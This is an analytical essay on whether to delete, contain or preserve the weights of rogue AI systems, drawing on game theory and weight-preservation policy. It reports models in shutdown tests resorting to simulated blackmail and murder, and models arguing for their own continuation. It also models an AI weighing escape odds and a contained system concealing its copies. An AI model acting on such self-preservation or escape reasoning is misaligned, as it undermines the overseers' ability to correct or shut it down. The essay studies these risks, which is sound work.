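How responders treat one AI system may affect how others behave. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to study a future in which AI systems match human abilities, pursue their own goals and plan strategically. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An "attack" by humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Each cell below lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

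| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI and the humans each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have 3,000 each if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the death penalty, which leaves no room for a harsher sentence. If a minor crime carried the death penalty, a criminal would have no reason to stop there. Similarly, if one serious violation always meant deletion, a system that had committed one would gain nothing by stopping, confessing or surrendering. This is a good argument for graduated responses, which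 leave a system something to lose at each stage.

#### Why a promise not to delete may fail

Salib and Goldstein show how humans might keep the peace by promising not to delete AI systems. In their example, a right not to be deleted raises the AI's payoff for obeying to 1,500, while the humans who put it to work get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking (1,500 against 1,000), and the humans do better by using it than by leaving it alone (3,500 against 3,000).

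But the bargain is fragile. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, for a total of more than 4,000.

The promise is also hard to believe. Keeping it burdens humans, and they could withdraw it later. If they expected AI systems to become more powerful, they would have a reason to strike while they still could. A company could also technically keep the promise by storing the old model's weights while giving nearly all its computers to a successor. Salib and Goldstein call this "starving" the original system, and weight escrow has much the same effect. For a system with goals in the world, a file that nobody will ever run may be no better than a deleted one.

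One proposal is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Trade benefits both sides, so many small exchanges can eventually be worth more to each than a successful attack. An AI might, for example, supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use as it likes.

The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other kinds of game might describe the situation better. Their model also fits a contained system poorly, because such a system has little power to attack. The incentives matter more to systems still at large or not yet trained. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's commitment to keep its models' weights, quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that future models will know how people treated earlier ones and form expectations from it.

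#### Deals with a contained system

A narrower idea is to make a deal with one particular system. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, suggests offering payment to misaligned AI systems that are too weak to take over if they admit their misalignment or do useful safety work. Such a system might accept because it expects a successor with different goals to replace it soon.

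A contained system could tell responders where its other copies are, which would be especially valuable. If it revealed enough of them to reduce q from 30% to 10%, storing it for ten years would leave a 19% risk of return, compared with 30% if responders had deleted it without asking. Responders could check that each copy was where the system said it was, but not that the list was complete, so a clever system might reveal most of its copies to protect the rest.

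#### Experiments with models facing replacement

Tests on existing models suggest that the prospect of replacement can affect their behavior. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), researchers led models in simulated settings to believe that they faced shutdown. Haggstrom recounts that some attempted blackmail and even murder within the simulation. Anthropic's preservation commitment describes other fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means and turned to harmful ones only when the scenario left it no others.

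These tests are weak evidence that promising to store a model's weights would help. They show what models may do when a scenario leaves them few other options, but they are a poor guide to how often real deployments would lead to the same behaviour. If a model objects because its successor will have different values, storing the old weights doesn't address the objection. Developers could test the promise's effect more directly by telling some models that their weights will be kept and others that theirs will be deleted, with everything else the same.

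#### Rewarding the wrong systems

A promise of survival can also backfire. Consider an AI system that values a successful escape at 100 units, continued obedience at 10 and the preservation of its weights at 5. Deletion is worth nothing to it. If p is the chance of success, an escape attempt is worthwhile when

p × 100 + (1 − p) × (value if caught) > value of obeying

| Policy | Value of obeying | Value if caught | Attempt worthwhile if p is above |
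|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every retired or rogue model | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Keep only rogue models, for study | 10 | 5 | 5.3% |
| Keep every model | 15 | 5 | 10.5% |
| Keep only obedient models | 15 | 0 | 15% |

The second policy, deleting ordinary models to save money but preserving rogue ones as evidence, is the worst because it gives a system that cares about its weights a reason to misbehave. A developer could easily adopt it by accident. Anthropic's policy of keeping ordinary retired models avoids this problem. Keeping only obedient models deters a first offence best, but leaves a system that has already broken a rule with nothing to lose. A sensible compromise would be to preserve systems that stop when told to and reveal what they did, while keeping deletion available for those that keep resisting.

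Haggstrom objects that a company should never have built an AI it needs to placate. This is a good argument about which models to release, but it is less useful once a dangerous one exists. Responders should still avoid conceding to a particular threat, since other systems might learn that threats work. A general policy that a developer publishes in advance carries less of this risk. *Model weight preservation* adds that nobody would believe an unconditional promise to keep weights, because people would break it in a severe emergency. A promise with stated safety exceptions is more credible.

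### Moral claims against deletion

Deletion might also wrong the system, if it has experiences or interests that matter morally. Nobody has established whether any current model does. Salib and Goldstein explain that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral standing or a being must also feel pleasure or pain, and that scientists have several competing theories of how consciousness arises.

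In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman recommend that, as a precaution, developers store enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, so that future people could revive them and improve their lives. They also suggest that people may owe compensation to misaligned systems restricted for public safety.

Containment also raises moral questions. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that many safety measures, including constraint, deception and surveillance, would be ethically troubling if the AI had moral standing. They find a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare and call for measures that serve both. By this standard, quarantine could be worse for a system than escrow. Investigators who lie to a model and put it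 through the same stressful test 200 times might harm it each time, whereas a model in escrow isn't running and so presumably feels nothing.

#### Who would survive in storage

It is unclear whether keeping the weights would preserve anyone. *Model weight preservation* considers whether moral standing might belong to the model in general, a particular piece of hardware running it, or a single conversation, which may move between machines. The essay compares weights to DNA. If scientists kept your DNA and used it to clone you after your death, you would not have survived.

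Weights differ from DNA because they contain most of a model's psychology. In response, the essay imagines a person in a distant galaxy with both your genes and your psychology, whose survival would not be yours either. If this is right, and what matters is the running instance, stopping it may end its existence even if the weights are safe. Preserving all the hardware that runs a model would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much as storing one copy, according to rough estimates that three AI models gave for the essay.

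Responders could at least save each instance's working text along with the weights, as they would in a careful forced pause anyway. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't help survival much, but it takes few resources and leaves more options open.

#### An indefinite pause and deletion

A system that never runs again has the same future whether its weights are stored or deleted. An indefinite pause is therefore morally better than deletion only if someone might restart the system, or if the system has a preference about its weights that deserves respect. If the chance of revival in good conditions is 5%, storage preserves a 5% chance of whatever further existence would be worth to the system. A review date with a real possibility of release could do more for the system than a promise to keep its weights forever.

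Retraining is a third possibility. In conversations with the essay's author, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would prefer modified weights to exact preservation. These answers are weak evidence of a real preference because they depend on training and on the wording of the question. Still, successful retraining could be better for everyone than decades in storage, though it would be hard to prove that it had removed the dangerous tendency rather than hidden it.

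Uncertainty about an AI system's moral standing is a good reason to spend a little money on storing it, but not to expose many people to serious danger. The ethics of self-defence permits necessary and proportionate force against human attackers, whose moral standing nobody doubts. An AI system whose standing is uncertain can hardly have a stronger claim to protection than they do.

### When each side is right

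Compared with storage, deletion prevents an extra expected harm of

P × (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − λ)^T] × H

where P is the probability that the system is rogue and H is the harm it would do if it returned. Deletion also destroys whatever the model was worth keeping for, including the chance that it is innocent, the evidence it contains and any moral claim it has. Call this V. Deletion is the better choice when the extra harm it prevents is greater than V.

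If P is 90%, q is 1%, λ is 1% and T is ten years, H has to be about 12 times V to justify deletion. If custodians can reduce λ to 0.1%, H has to be more than 110 times V. Secure custody therefore weakens the case for deletion considerably, though a large enough H can still justify it.

Elimination is the right response when strong evidence of different kinds shows that a system is rogue, responders have almost certainly found every copy, and a single escape could kill a great many people. The case for it is stronger still if no custodian can protect the model from theft or resist pressure to release it. Investigators should normally finish their most important tests before the system is destroyed, unless even a short delay is too dangerous.

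Containment can replace elimination when the accusation is still in dispute, or when independent custodians can keep the weights offline and no one needs to run them. It can also do so when unknown copies probably exist and studying the known one would help people defend against the rest. Deleting the developer's copy would achieve almost nothing if the model's weights are already public.

When a system has spread across machines that people depend on, neither containment nor elimination is enough by itself. Leaving the networks off would do too much harm, so responders have to remove the system from those machines before reconnecting them. They can still keep one encrypted copy offline, with a fixed date for deciding whether to delete it.
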